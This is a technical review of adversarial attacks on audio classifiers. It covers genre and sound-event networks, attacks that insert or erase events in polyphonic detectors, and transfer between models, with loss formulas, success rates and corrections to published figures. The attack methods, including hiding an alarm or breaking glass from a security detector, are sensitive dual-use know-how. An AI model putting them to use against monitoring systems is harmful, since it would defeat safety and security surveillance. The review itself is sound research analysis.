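The small sets of frequencies that are enough to produce a label support Sturm's argument better than the changed labels do. Most genre networks needed less than 1% of the frequencies to label a recording as classical, though rock took between 10% and 40%. When Kelly and Chockler added together these frequencies from 99 classical recordings, three of the five networks still labelled the mixture as classical, although such mixtures don't sound like any particular genre to a human. Two networks also needed frequencies near 8,000 Hz, the top of the range in these recordings,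 for some hip-hop, metal and pop, and the 2015 changes were also at high frequencies. The mixtures reveal more about what the label depends on than an adversarial example does, because they are still labelled classical after losing nearly everything a listener would call classical, while an adversarial example shows that a tiny change can make a network mislabel music.

Kelly and Chockler's follow-up from April 2026, *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*, tested each network's scraps on the others. Five genre networks with accuracies between 0.82 and 0.91 accepted one another's scraps only about 26% of the time, with rates for individual pairs between 15% and 47%. Kelly and Chockler reason that networks which had all learned real musical cues should agree almost always, so each must be relying partly on cues of its own. But the procedure strips a recording down to the least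 that one particular network will accept, and even two classifiers that rely on real musical cues could disagree about so little of a recording. Average rates were higher, between 37% and 49%, for fuller signals, whose removal from the recording also changes the label. Both studies used already trained networks and set aside GTZAN's known faults, so neither shows how far those accuracies would fall under the separation of artists that lowered the 2015 system's accuracy by 32 points.

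## Sound-event classifiers: from single labels to overlapping sounds

A sound-event classifier gives a whole recording one everyday label, such as gunshot, flute or bus. These labels are more distinct than genres, so mistakes are easier to identify. The mistakes can also be more serious. Subramanian and colleagues mention surveillance systems that detect gunfire and self-driving cars that detect horns. In 2019 they ran the main attacks from image classification, including DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, on five sound-event classifiers. An attack from October 2025 was aimed at a harder target: detectors that report several overlapping sounds and when each one starts and stops.

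### Five networks from a public challenge

The five networks came from code published by entrants to DCASE 2018, a sound-recognition competition. Each assigns a sound one of 41 labels. VGG13 is a plain convolutional network. CRNN adds a recurrent layer that processes the sequence forwards and backwards, and GCNN adds learned gates that control how much of each filter's output passes on. The other two are DenseNets, whose blocks pass on their input along with their output. Dense-mel takes log-mel spectrograms, as the first three networks do, while dense-wav takes the raw waveform.

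The attacks changed the audio samples directly, so they needed no repair step like the one in Kereliuk and colleagues' genre attack. Subramanian and colleagues tested the untargeted attacks on 246 recordings, six per label. White noise, which involves no search, changed 21% of the labels at an SNR of 20 dB, and the fast gradient sign method changed 31% at the same SNR. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner changed over 99% with perturbations about 30 dB weaker, or roughly 3% of the amplitude.

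The fast gradient sign method did only slightly better than noise, which is surprising because it easily beat noise on images. The logarithm in the log-mel input may explain this. The method changes every sample by an equal-sized step, which in near-silence can multiply the energy in a frequency band many thousandfold. A gradient computed before the step can't reliably predict the effect of so large a change. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner instead recompute the gradient at each step. Subramanian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

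The next table gives the results for each network. Both attacks succeeded on at least 98% of the recordings in every row. "Confidence" is the average probability that the network gave to the new, wrong label.

| Network | Test accuracy | DeepFool, SNR | DeepFool, confidence | Carlini–Wagner, SNR | Carlini–Wagner, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 81% | 52.5 dB | 0.22 | 52.1 dB | 0.59 |
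| CRNN | 84% | 49.4 dB | 0.29 | 50.6 dB | 0.60 |
| GCNN | 84% | 51.0 dB | 0.23 | 51.3 dB | 0.59 |
| dense-mel | 90% | 55.4 dB | 0.50 | 55.7 dB | 0.92 |
| dense-wav | 86% | 41.8 dB | 0.52 | 45.6 dB | 0.89 |

The two attacks needed perturbations of similar size, but DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary. On VGG13, it left the new label with a probability of 0.22 and the original label with 0.17. The Carlini–Wagner attack left the original label with only 0.02. Few of the examples from either attack fooled any of the other four networks, and many failed after added noise, heavy MP3 compression or reverberation.

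The two DenseNets share an architecture, so they can be used to compare input forms. Fooling the waveform version took a perturbation with about five times the amplitude needed for the other with DeepFool, and three times with Carlini–Wagner. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks fed raw audio may be more robust. This is consistent with how the logarithm magnifies small changes in quiet passages, but the evidence comes from one pair of networks, and even the waveform version was fooled by a perturbation with less than 1% of the recording's amplitude.

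### Errors in the reported decibels

The SNRs in the paper's summary table do not match the rows above. The summary gives 41.8 dB for DeepFool and 46.2 dB for Carlini–Wagner, but the rows average 50.0 and 51.1 dB. The DeepFool figure is identical to the one in the dense-wav row, so it may be a copying error. In their companion paper on the same examples, Subramanian and colleagues report averages of 50 and 51.3 dB, which supports the rows.

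The discrepancy is larger for the targeted attacks. The team picked six instruments (bass drum, snare drum, cello, violin, clarinet and oboe) and six recordings of each. They tried to get each of the 36 recordings classified as each of the other five instruments, for 180 attempts per network and attack. The paper reports average SNRs between 50 and 62 dB for L-BFGS, depending on the pair of instruments, and between 93 and 109 dB for Carlini–Wagner.

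The Carlini–Wagner figures are hard to believe. They average 103 dB, which would mean the perturbation's amplitude was about 1/140,000 of the recording's. The smallest step in an ordinary 16-bit sound file is 1/32,768 of the full range, so rounding would wipe out most of the perturbation. The companion paper gives 50.5 dB for the same attack, about half as much, while its figure for L-BFGS, 56.3 dB, agrees with the original table. The doubling could come from using the energy ratio in the formula instead of the amplitude ratio, which gives exactly twice the right answer.

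The correction reverses the 2019 paper's conclusion that Carlini–Wagner needs smaller perturbations than L-BFGS. On the corrected figures, Carlini–Wagner's perturbations were about 6 dB larger. But L-BFGS reached the chosen label less often, so its smaller perturbations don't make it the better attack. The averages probably cover only successful attempts, which would leave the hard cases where L-BFGS failed out of its average.

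### Similar instruments were no easier to confuse

Subramanian and colleagues chose the six instruments to find out whether adversarial examples have an acoustic explanation. They found that changing a label between similar-sounding instruments, such as cello and violin, did not tend to take a smaller perturbation than changing it between dissimilar ones, such as cello and snare drum. They concluded that the label changes are not acoustically explainable.

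Their tables broadly support this. The six instruments form three pairs of close relatives: cello and violin, clarinet and oboe, and bass drum and snare drum. Under L-BFGS, recordings of all six instruments needed a slightly weaker perturbation to be classified as the relative than the average for the other four targets, but the difference was only 0.9 dB, or about 10% in amplitude. Under Carlini–Wagner, the relative required a stronger perturbation on average. The choice of original mattered far more than the choice of target. Under L-BFGS, bass drums changed label at 60.6 dB on average and snare drums at 51.3 dB.

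Similarly, the untargeted attacks showed no obvious pairs of labels that replaced each other. DeepFool changed the labels of a large share of the recordings to "tearing", while the most common new label under Carlini–Wagner was "telephone". Tearing paper makes a broad, hissing noise, and many perturbations look roughly like a faint hiss to an untrained eye, so the peak at "tearing" could conceivably have an acoustic explanation, though nobody has checked.

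It is tempting to conclude that the networks had not learned what instruments sound like. The experiment cannot support this, and a linear classifier shows why. Suppose such a classifier has a separate set of weights for each instrument. By the same reasoning as in DeepFool, the shortest distance from a cello recording to the violin side of the boundary is

$$d=\frac{s_{\text{cello}}(x)-s_{\text{violin}}(x)}{\lVert w_{\text{cello}}-w_{\text{violin}}\rVert_2}.$$

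If the classifier has learned that violins and cellos sound alike, it gives the violin a fairly high score on a cello recording, so the gap between the two scores is small. But the weights for the two instruments are also similar, so that small gap is divided by a small number. Suppose the score gap is 2 for the violin and 6 for the snare drum, and their weights differ from the cello's by 4 and 12. The distance is 0.5 in both cases. A classifier with excellent knowledge of timbre could therefore produce the pattern that Subramanian and colleagues found.

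The result shows that the size of a successful perturbation is a poor measure of how similar two sounds are to a network. The mistakes the five networks make on unaltered recordings would be a better guide to what they learned. If they often misclassify cellos as violins but hardly ever as drums, they must have learned something about timbre. The 2019 paper does not compare how often the networks make each kind of mistake.

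### Nobody tested whether the changes were audible

Subramanian and colleagues write that adversarial examples in audio can be almost indistinguishable from the originals to the human ear. They infer this from the SNR and ran no listening test. The preprint refers readers to sound examples, but the footnote contains only a promise to add the link.

At an SNR of 50 dB, the inference is reasonable for steady sounds. If a recording plays at 70 dB, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner, the perturbation averages 20 dB, which is quieter than most rooms. The inference is weaker for short sounds such as a snare drum hit, because nothing covers the perturbation in the silence that follows. In the paper's spectrogram of one altered glockenspiel recording, the Carlini–Wagner attack added noise to the silence at the end, while DeepFool added little there. A listener on headphones might notice the Carlini–Wagner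 noise but miss DeepFool's, even at equal SNR.

### Later classifiers, and attackers without the weights

The 2018 networks were trained on about 9,000 recordings. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) tests two fine-tuned versions of CNN14, a network pretrained on a much larger collection. One sorts short city sounds from the UrbanSound8K dataset into ten classes, with 86% accuracy on unaltered clips. The other sorts ten-second recordings into ten kinds of urban scene, with 77% accuracy.

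Their own attack uses a network, the generator, trained in advance against the classifier's weights, so each new recording takes a single pass instead of a gradient search. A neural audio codec, a program that compresses sound with a neural network, first turns the recording into a much shorter series of numbers. The generator adds a perturbation to these numbers, and the codec turns the result back into sound.

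| Attack on CNN14 | City sounds, any wrong label | City sounds, chosen label | Urban scenes, any wrong label | Urban scenes, chosen label | Time per city-sound clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 45% | 12% | 84% | 15% | 0.71 s |
| Repeated gradient steps | 50% | 30% | 92% | 77% | 1.24 s |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95% | 92% | 99.8% | 97% | 6.14 s |
| Codec generator | 99% | 97% | 100% | 94% | 0.004 s |

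Large-scale pretraining evidently did not remove the weakness, since the Carlini–Wagner attack still changed nearly every label, as it had in 2019. Repeated gradient steps did poorly, probably because each step was set as large as the whole permitted change, 0.01 per sample, which left little room for a careful search.

The comparison between the generator and the other attacks is harder to interpret. Bhattacharya and colleagues limited the gradient-step attacks to a change of 0.01 per sample, but they limited the generator only in the codec's compressed numbers, and they report neither SNRs nor a listening test. Passing a recording through the codec changes it even without an attack, and they do not report how many labels that alone would alter. The speed result is more solid. The generator takes four milliseconds per clip, so an attacker could alter sound as it arrives. That speed does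 not depend on the codec, since an older generator that adds its perturbation directly to the waveform took five milliseconds and changed 98% of the city-sound labels.

All of these attacks need the network's weights. Those in Alexandropoulos's master's thesis, *Adversarial attacks and robustness in deep neural networks for sound event detection* (2025), use only the network's outputs. His most effective method, particle swarm optimisation, keeps a population of candidate perturbations and moves them towards the ones that have worked best so far. Against a fine-tuned version of AudioCLIP, a large pretrained network, it succeeded 76% of the time at 5 dB, where the perturbation has more than half the amplitude of the recording. At 15 to 20 dB, the success rate was around 40–50% for vulnerable networks and below 20% for more robust ones, such as the transformer PaSST. In the 2019 experiments,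 white noise alone changed 21% of labels at 20 dB. The networks and recordings differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that at moderate volume, a search without the weights gains little over white noise against the more robust networks.

### Detectors of overlapping sounds

A single label is of limited use to a monitoring system, because several things happen at once in a street or kitchen. Polyphonic sound-event detection instead produces a grid. Each column is a short time frame, each row is a type of event, and each cell holds a confidence score for that event occurring in that frame. The system reports an event wherever the score exceeds a threshold, so it can report speech from 2 to 8 seconds and an alarm from 3 to 6 seconds in the same recording.

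Su, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, attack such detectors by inserting an event into the grid (Mirage) or deleting one (Mute). They believe theirs is the first attack on polyphonic detection. Earlier work had simpler targets. For example, dos Santos and Nilizadeh (2021), in *Audio Attacks and Defenses against AED Systems*, added noise to recordings to fool detectors of one particular sound. Alexandropoulos's thesis uses datasets that give each clip a single label, although its title includes "sound event detection".

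An attacker cannot easily change one cell alone, because the cells are not independent. A detector uses the surrounding frames to classify each frame, since a faint ringing is more likely to be an alarm if an alarm was ringing a moment earlier. *Multi-Iteration Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Transformers for Sound Event Detection with Heterogeneous Datasets* (2024) describes a typical design, in which a convolutional network and a transformer each turn the clip into a sequence of features and a recurrent network reads the combined sequence to produce the grid. A change in the fourth second can therefore alter the output for the seventh. The detector also computes the rows for speech, alarms and dogs from the same features, so a perturbation that suppresses the alarm will usually shift the other rows.

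Su and colleagues found that an ordinary attack, which optimises only for the attacker's intended change, often makes the detector report other events that are not there. They argue that such odd outputs would reveal the attack. An operator would have reason to listen to the recording if the detector stopped reporting speech as well as the alarm, or reported a dog barking in an empty factory.

### A penalty for every other change

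Su and colleagues restrict the perturbation to the stretch of time they want to edit. This alone is not enough, because the other rows in that stretch and the neighbouring frames still react. They therefore add a second term to the loss. Let $T$ be the set of cells that the attacker wants to change, $y^*$ the wanted value in each (0 to delete an event, 1 to insert it), $y$ the detector's original yes-or-no answer, and $p$ its confidence on the altered recording. Both terms use the standard loss for yes-or-no answers,

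$$\ell(y,p)=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p),$$

which is near zero when the confidence agrees with the answer and grows quickly when it does not. The attack then solves

$$\min_r\;\sum_{T}\ell(y^*,p)\;+\;\alpha\sum_{\text{all other cells}}\ell(y,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert r\rVert_\infty\le\tau.$$

The first sum pushes the target cells to their new values. The second, which Su and colleagues call the preservation loss, penalizes any change to the original output elsewhere. The constant $\alpha$ weights this penalty, and $\tau$ limits the change to any one sample. The attack is white-box because it uses the gradient of this loss, computed through the detector.

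To see how the second sum works, suppose a detector knows ten kinds of event and receives a ten-second clip. To keep the grid small, let each frame last one second, which gives 100 cells. An alarm rings during three of the seconds while someone is talking. In those three frames, the detector's confidence is 0.9 for the alarm and 0.8 for speech, and it reports any event above 0.5. The attacker wants to erase the alarm from the detector's output.

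Before the attack, each alarm cell contributes $-\log(1-0.9)=2.3$ to the first sum, for a total of 6.9. A crude perturbation might lower the alarm to 0.1 but also reduce speech to 0.4 in the same three frames. The first sum falls to 0.3, so an ordinary attack would accept this solution. But each speech cell's loss rises from 0.22 to 0.92, which adds 2.1 to the second sum. With $\alpha=50$, the value that Su and colleagues used for one of their detectors, this adds 104 to the total loss, far more than the 6.6 saved on the alarm, so the search rejects this perturbation. A subtler perturbation that lowers the alarm only to 0.3 and leaves speech at 0.8 reduces the first sum to 1.1 without increasing the second, and the detector then reports speech but no alarm.

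### How well the edits worked

Su and colleagues tested a convolutional recurrent network that won in the 2017 DCASE challenge (not the CRNN above) and ATST-SED, a recent transformer. The recordings came from two public datasets. DESED has ten-second clips of domestic sounds, and TUT-SED has longer street recordings, which the team cut into 25-second pieces. They drew 1,000 samples at random, and each edit covered three seconds.

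They compared their method with three attacks designed for speech systems. Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack on speech recognition perturbs the whole recording, while FAAG perturbs only part of it. ARO targets acoustic features that different models share, to make its adversarial examples transfer better.

Three percentages describe the outcome. The success rate is the share of target cells that changed as intended, and the unintended editing rate is the share of all other cells that changed. Editing precision combines them as the share of the whole grid that ended up as the attacker wanted:

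$$\text{editing precision}=\frac{\text{target cells changed}+\text{other cells left alone}}{\text{all cells}}.$$

The paper's main figures are editing precisions of 94.6% on the recurrent network and 99.1% on the transformer. High precision can be misleading when few cells are targets. In the alarm example, only three cells in 100 are targets, so an attacker who does nothing scores 97%. The crude perturbation that erased both the alarm and the speech also scores 97%, because it changes the three target cells correctly but wrongly changes three others.

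The same problem affects the published results. Editing precision is an average of the other two percentages, weighted by the number of cells, so we can calculate the share of target cells from the three figures. It is about 2% for the recurrent network and 3% for the transformer. These shares match a three-second edit to one of six event types in a 25-second TUT-SED clip and to one of ten in a DESED clip, respectively, so the two detectors were probably tested on different datasets. The table adds the score for doing nothing and, in the last column, the number of unwanted changes for each wanted one, both calculated from these shares.

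| Detector and attack | Success rate | Unintended editing rate | Editing precision | SNR | Unwanted changes per wanted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Recurrent network* | | | | | |
| Doing nothing | 0% | 0% | 98% | – | – |
| Carlini–Wagner (speech version) | 91.3% | 12.2% | 87.8% | 13.0 dB | 6.6 |
| FAAG | 76.7% | 2.1% | 97.5% | 19.4 dB | 1.4 |
| ARO | 92.8% | 14.6% | 85.6% | 10.0 dB | 7.7 |
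| Mirage and Mute | 81.8% | 5.2% | 94.6% | 20.2 dB | 3.1 |
| *ATST-SED transformer* | | | | | |
| Doing nothing | 0% | 0% | 97% | – | – |
| Carlini–Wagner (speech version) | 99.1% | 3.6% | 96.5% | 9.3 dB | 1.2 |
| FAAG | 50.9% | 0.5% | 98.0% | 13.6 dB | 0.3 |
| ARO | 99.2% | 3.6% | 96.5% | 7.3 dB | 1.2 |
| Mirage and Mute | 91.8% | 0.7% | 99.1% | 13.6 dB | 0.2 |

Against the transformer, the method works as Su and colleagues claim. It changed 92% of the target cells, with about one unwanted change for every four wanted ones. At the same SNR, FAAG changed 51% of the target cells. Carlini–Wagner and ARO changed 99%, but made at least as many unwanted changes as wanted ones.

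Against the recurrent network, by contrast, every attack scored below the 98% obtained with no attack. Mirage and Mute made about three unwanted changes for each wanted one, half as many as Carlini–Wagner, but an operator would still have a fair chance of noticing them. FAAG made fewer unwanted changes, but its success rate was slightly lower.

It is not entirely clear how much of the gain comes from the preservation loss, because the older attacks also differ from the new one in other ways. The best evidence is a test in which Su and colleagues varied $\alpha$ over eight values. They found a trade-off between changing the target cells and leaving the others alone, and settled on $\alpha=10$ for the recurrent network and 50 for the transformer. An attacker who cares more about erasing the alarm than about going unnoticed can choose a lower value.

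In a harder test, Su and colleagues made three two-second edits to each clip at once. On the transformer, Mirage and Mute changed 97% of the target cells and 1.1% of the others, while Carlini–Wagner's unintended editing rate rose from 3.6% to 9.2%. In the paper's example, the goal was to insert an alarm between the first and third seconds of a clip. Carlini–Wagner inserted it but also altered speech and alarm events elsewhere, and FAAG activated only part of the alarm. Mirage and Mute inserted the whole alarm and changed nothing else, though the researchers acknowledge that no method achieves this result for every clip.

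The researchers suggest that the older detector resisted better because it combines several models. If each detector was tested on a different dataset, the recordings may explain the difference instead. The attack on the recurrent network also had a tighter limit, 0.02 per sample compared with 0.05 for the transformer.

### Loud perturbations and unknown recordings

The edits change the detector's output precisely, but they are probably audible. Su and colleagues measure audibility only by SNR and report no listening test. Their SNRs of 13.6 and 20.2 dB are far below the 50 dB of the 2019 attacks. Kereliuk and colleagues could hear the changes in their songs even at average SNRs of 27 and 35 dB.

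The SNR also covers the whole clip, while the perturbation lasts only three seconds. If the recording is equally loud throughout, the SNR within those three seconds is about 5 dB lower for a ten-second clip and 9 dB lower for a 25-second one. That leaves roughly 8 dB for the transformer and 11 dB for the recurrent network, so the perturbation has between a quarter and two-fifths of the amplitude of the sound it covers. Loud street noise might mask some of it. In a quiet house, anyone listening to the recording would almost certainly hear a burst of noise where the alarm used to be. The detector would still miss the alarm, so the attack could work against a system whose audio no one listens to.

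Su and colleagues did not test transfer either. They included ARO, an attack designed for transfer, but tested it only on the detector it was optimised against. It remains unknown whether an example built on the transformer would fool the recurrent network or a commercial detector.

The motivating case is a burglar who hides the sound of a forced door or breaking glass from a security system. The burglar would need more than the detector's weights, because the experiments compute each perturbation for a specific stored recording and add it to that recording, and a burglar cannot know in advance how the glass will sound at the microphone. The attack fits someone who can alter a recording before the detector processes it, such as an insider with access to the audio stream or a person who submits the file.

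## Whether an attack on one audio model fools another

Most of the attacks described so far need the target model's weights. Outsiders attacking a commercial copyright detector don't have these, so they have to develop the attack on a substitute model and rely on it transferring. Published transfer rates between audio networks range from zero to nearly 80%. Much of that spread seems to come from differences in how loud the perturbations were, and some of the reported transfer may be just the effect of ordinary noise.

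### Five networks tested against one another in 2019

Subramanian and colleagues attacked each of their five sound-event networks with DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, then tested the resulting examples on the other four. The table shows how often the victim network's label changed. The SNR is the average for the two attacks.

| Built on | SNR | Tried on VGG13 | Tried on CRNN | Tried on GCNN | Tried on dense-mel | Tried on dense-wav |
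|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 52 dB | – | 5.9% | 6.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CRNN | 50 dB | 5.7% | – | 4.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GCNN | 51 dB | 10.0% | 6.7% | – | 0.4% | 0% |
| dense-mel | 56 dB | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.6% | – | 0.2% |
| dense-wav | 44 dB | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 0.6% | – |

Every percentage matches a whole number of examples out of 492, two for each of the 246 recordings, so 0.2% is one example. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that a shared architecture helps attacks transfer, because the only example that fooled dense-wav came from the other DenseNet. One example is far too few to support that claim.

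They also suggest that similar input processing helps attacks transfer, and the evidence for this is better. VGG13, CRNN and GCNN compute their log-mel spectrograms in the same way, and attacks on one fooled another in 5 to 10% of cases. But their architectures are also similar, since CRNN and GCNN are both variations on VGG13.

The target model's confidence may matter too. The two DenseNets were much harder to fool than the other three networks, and on unaltered recordings they gave the correct label an average probability of about 0.95, compared with about 0.7 for the others.

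The size of the perturbation is another likely factor. Adversarial examples built on dense-wav fooled VGG13, CRNN and GCNN about two to three times as often as those built on dense-mel, even though dense-wav takes the raw waveform and those three networks do not. The dense-wav perturbations had about four times the amplitude of the dense-mel ones.

### Why a larger perturbation transfers better

Two linear classifiers are enough to show the effect of size. Let $\theta$ be the angle between their weight vectors and $d$ the distance from a recording to the victim's decision boundary. An attack on the substitute moves the recording straight towards the substitute's boundary by a distance $\lVert r\rVert$. Only part of that movement is also movement towards the victim's boundary, so the victim's label changes only if

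$$\lVert r\rVert\cos\theta > d.$$

Suppose the recording is at distance 1 from both boundaries and $\cos\theta=0.1$. The smallest perturbation that fools the substitute has length 1, but it moves the recording only a tenth of the way to the victim's boundary. To fool both classifiers, the attacker has to make this perturbation ten times as large, which lowers the SNR by 20 dB. DeepFool stops just past the substitute's boundary, so its examples should rarely transfer.

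The formula also explains why a confident victim is harder to fool. Higher confidence usually means the recording is further from the boundary, so $d$ is larger.

### Louder examples in 2020

In 2020, Subramanian, Pankajakshan and colleagues tested the same five networks again in *A Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, this time with VGG13 as the only substitute. They chose a random wrong label for each of 1,600 test recordings and used a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, which succeeded on VGG13 for 1,479 of them. For each victim, they excluded the recordings it had misclassified before the attack.

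In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of examples to which the victim model assigned any wrong label. The second is the share to which it assigned the label the attacker had chosen. The last three rows show versions of VGG13 that the team trained differently to see whether transfer would change.

| Version of VGG13 | CRNN | GCNN | dense-mel | dense-wav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.4% / 23.6% | 43.9% / 30.6% | 8.9% / 0.2% | 4.5% / 0.2% |
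| Trained on the outputs of dense-mel | 43.1% / 9.2% | 37.5% / 8.5% | 12.2% / 0.5% | 6.1% / 0.2% |
| Trained on the outputs of CRNN | 41.4% / 9.2% | 36.7% / 9.5% | – | – |
| Trained without normalisation | 38.9% / 21.5% | 41.9% / 30.4% | – | – |

The transfer rate from VGG13 to CRNN rose from 5.9% in 2019 to 41.4% in the later test. The average SNR of the examples built on VGG13 fell from 52 dB to about 29 dB, so the perturbations had about fourteen times the amplitude. The linear picture predicts this kind of rise in transfer when perturbations are larger.

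The attack had also changed. In 2019, any wrong label counted as success, and VGG13 gave it with only low or moderate confidence. In 2020, the attack aimed at a particular label and stopped when the SNR fell below 20 dB, the probability of that label passed 0.95, or 5,000 steps had run. An example that VGG13 misclassifies with 95% confidence may transfer well for reasons other than the size of its perturbation. To measure the effect of size alone, researchers would have to amplify the same perturbations and test them on the same victim models, as Szegedy and colleagues did with handwritten digits.

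As printed, the stopping rule uses the probability given by the "target model", the paper's term for the victim. An attack following that rule would have needed the victim's outputs, so it would not have tested transfer alone. The team probably meant the substitute, because they tried the same 1,479 examples on all four victims.

The study compares the SNRs of examples that transferred with those of examples that did not. The perturbations that transferred were louder on average, but only by 0.2 to 2.4 dB, while individual examples typically varied by about 6 dB. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the difference does not mean much. But this comparison could easily hide an effect of perturbation size on transfer. The attack had to add the largest perturbations to the recordings that VGG13 classified most firmly, and the other networks may well classify those recordings firmly too, which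 would make transfer less likely.

The victim network's confidence made a clearer difference. When an adversarial example fooled dense-wav, the network had given the correct label an average probability of 0.57 on the unaltered recording, compared with 0.90 when the example failed. The paper describes this as a positive correlation between probability and transfer, but its numbers show that transfer was more common when the probability was low.

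Transfer also varied widely between sounds. Examples made from fireworks recordings fooled CRNN 88% of the time, and examples made from electric piano recordings fooled dense-mel 41% of the time, more than four times the overall rate for that model. Each label had only about 30 test recordings on average, so these figures are rough.

### Distillation and normalisation made little difference

Subramanian and colleagues hoped to improve transfer by making the substitute more like the victim. They used knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's output probabilities. An attacker could do the same with any service that reveals its probabilities.

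When VGG13 learned from dense-mel, its adversarial examples fooled dense-mel 12.2% of the time, up from 8.9%. Transfer to dense-wav rose by the same proportion, although VGG13 had never learned from dense-wav. VGG13 may have learned something common to both DenseNets, or its examples may have become more disruptive. Learning from CRNN did not change transfer to CRNN, and it cut the share of examples that CRNN gave the attacker's chosen label from 23.6% to 9.2%.

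The original VGG13 was trained with mixup, which blends pairs of recordings and their labels, but the distilled versions were not. The drop in chosen labels could therefore come from either distillation or the lack of mixup.

Z-score normalisation, the kind of rescaling that Kereliuk and colleagues applied to their spectrograms, also made little difference. Leaving it out when training VGG13 lowered transfer by only about two percentage points.

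Subramanian and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer when both networks process input sound in the same way, and that transfer almost disappears when the settings differ. Dense-mel and VGG13 both use 64 mel bands and windows of 1,024 samples, but dense-mel moves forward 128 samples between windows while VGG13 moves 512. That is a small difference to explain a fall in transfer from over 40% to 8.9%, and dense-mel also has a different architecture, training procedure and level of confidence. Testing a version of VGG13 with dense-mel's input settings would have separated these explanations.

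### Some of the transfer may be ordinary noise

The transfer rates for the two DenseNets are low enough that plain noise might explain them. In the 2019 experiments, white noise at 20 dB changed 21% of labels across the five networks. The 2020 perturbations averaged about 29 dB, or roughly a third of the white noise's amplitude. Noise at that level would change fewer labels, but it could plausibly change 4.5% or 8.9% of them. The 2020 study did not test noise of the same strength, so it cannot rule this out. Szegedy and colleagues had run such a test in their work on digits.

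This control is especially important for networks with log-mel inputs. The logarithm magnifies small changes in quiet passages, so a perturbation there can disturb the network regardless of the direction in which it was meant to push the network.

The chosen labels partly make up for the missing test. Each was picked at random from 40 wrong labels, so examples that merely disturb the victim model should produce the chosen label in about one of every 40 mistakes. According to the study's percentages, dense-mel misclassified about 119 examples, and about three of those mistakes matched the chosen label, about as many as expected by chance. Dense-wav misclassified about 56, and two or three matched, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

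The results for the other two networks are very different. Of the examples that fooled GCNN, 70% made it output the chosen label, and for CRNN the share was 57%. Noise could not produce shares this high, so the attack on VGG13 carried over to its two close relatives, but there is no sign that it carried over to the DenseNets.

### Higher rates between networks that take spectrograms as pictures

Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022) report much higher rates in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*. They tested ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, three convolutional networks originally designed for photographs, on three datasets of everyday sounds. Each network received a recording as a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. The team compared pictures made from magnitude spectrograms, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs, a compact summary of the spectrum's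 shape) and wavelet transforms, which analyse the sound with short wave-like functions instead of steady tones.

They ran six attacks, including DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, and tested the altered pictures on the other two networks. The table shows averages of the published figures over all pairs of networks and all three datasets.

| Picture of the sound | Lowest transfer | Average transfer | Highest transfer |
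|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 48% | 58% | 69% |
| Magnitude spectrogram | 52% | 62% | 74% |
| Wavelet transform | 51% | 69% | 77% |

Esmaeilpour and colleagues recommend MFCCs to anyone who wants to limit transfer. The benefit is modest, since more than half the examples still transferred. ResNet-18 was also less accurate with MFCCs, labelling only about 70% of unaltered recordings correctly, compared with between 80% and 95% with wavelets.

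This experiment differs from the 2020 study in several ways that favour transfer, which may explain why its rates seem to contradict that study's. Most importantly, the attack here altered the picture itself, which went straight into the victim network. In the 2020 study, an example built on VGG13 first had to pass through dense-mel's own input processing, which divides the sound into different windows.

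The perturbations may also have been much larger. For some attacks, the team tried a range of strengths with no fixed upper limit, and the transfer figures are averages over these settings. The team gave no SNR or other measure of perturbation size with these figures, so they cannot be placed on the same scale as the 2020 results. All three networks were also pretrained before the team adapted them to sound. If they were pretrained on the same photographs, as is common for these networks, they would have started with similar features.

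The transfer figures may also include recordings that the victim model would have misclassified without an attack. With MFCCs, these errors could account for up to about 30 percentage points. They cannot explain the overall pattern, because transfer was highest with wavelets, where the networks made the fewest ordinary mistakes. An earlier paper from the same group found that adversarial examples also transfer between such networks and support vector machines, an older type of classifier.

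These results have limited value for attacks that use an actual recording, because the altered spectrograms were never converted back to sound. Esmaeilpour and colleagues regard that conversion as straightforward, but a spectrogram reduced to 128 by 128 pixels has lost much of the detail needed to rebuild the recording, and many altered spectrograms match no real sound. Their attacks were much less successful in a brief test on waveform networks, where they lowered accuracy by 30% on average. Multiplying the altered waveform by a small random number restored the correct label, which suggests that these examples are too fragile to be likely to transfer.

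### From an attacked spectrogram to a waveform network

Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, trained two convolutional networks on the genre dataset GTZAN, one that takes spectrograms and one that takes raw waveforms. They attacked the spectrogram network, rebuilt the audio from the altered spectrogram magnitudes and the original phase, and gave the result to the waveform network.

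To check whether rebuilding a recording damages it enough to cause mistakes, the team also rebuilt recordings they had not attacked. The waveform network was as accurate on these as on the originals, so rebuilding did not cause the mistakes on the attacked recordings.

| Recording | Accuracy of the spectrogram network | Accuracy of the waveform network | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 78% | – |
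| Rebuilt without an attack | – | 78% | over 90 dB |
| Fast gradient sign | 17% | 28% | 14.6 dB |
| Repeated gradient steps | 10% | 33% | 20.2 dB |

The waveform network lost more than half its accuracy under both attacks. This effect is much larger than the 4.5% transfer from VGG13 to dense-wav, which was also from a spectrogram-input network to a waveform-input one.

The most obvious reason is that the perturbations are louder. At 14.6 dB, the perturbation has about five times the average amplitude of those in the 2020 study, and at 20.2 dB, nearly three times. The two attacks in the table also suggest that loudness matters. Repeated steps did more damage to the spectrogram network, whose gradient the attacker could follow, but the fast gradient sign method, with a cruder perturbation about twice as strong, did more damage to the waveform network.

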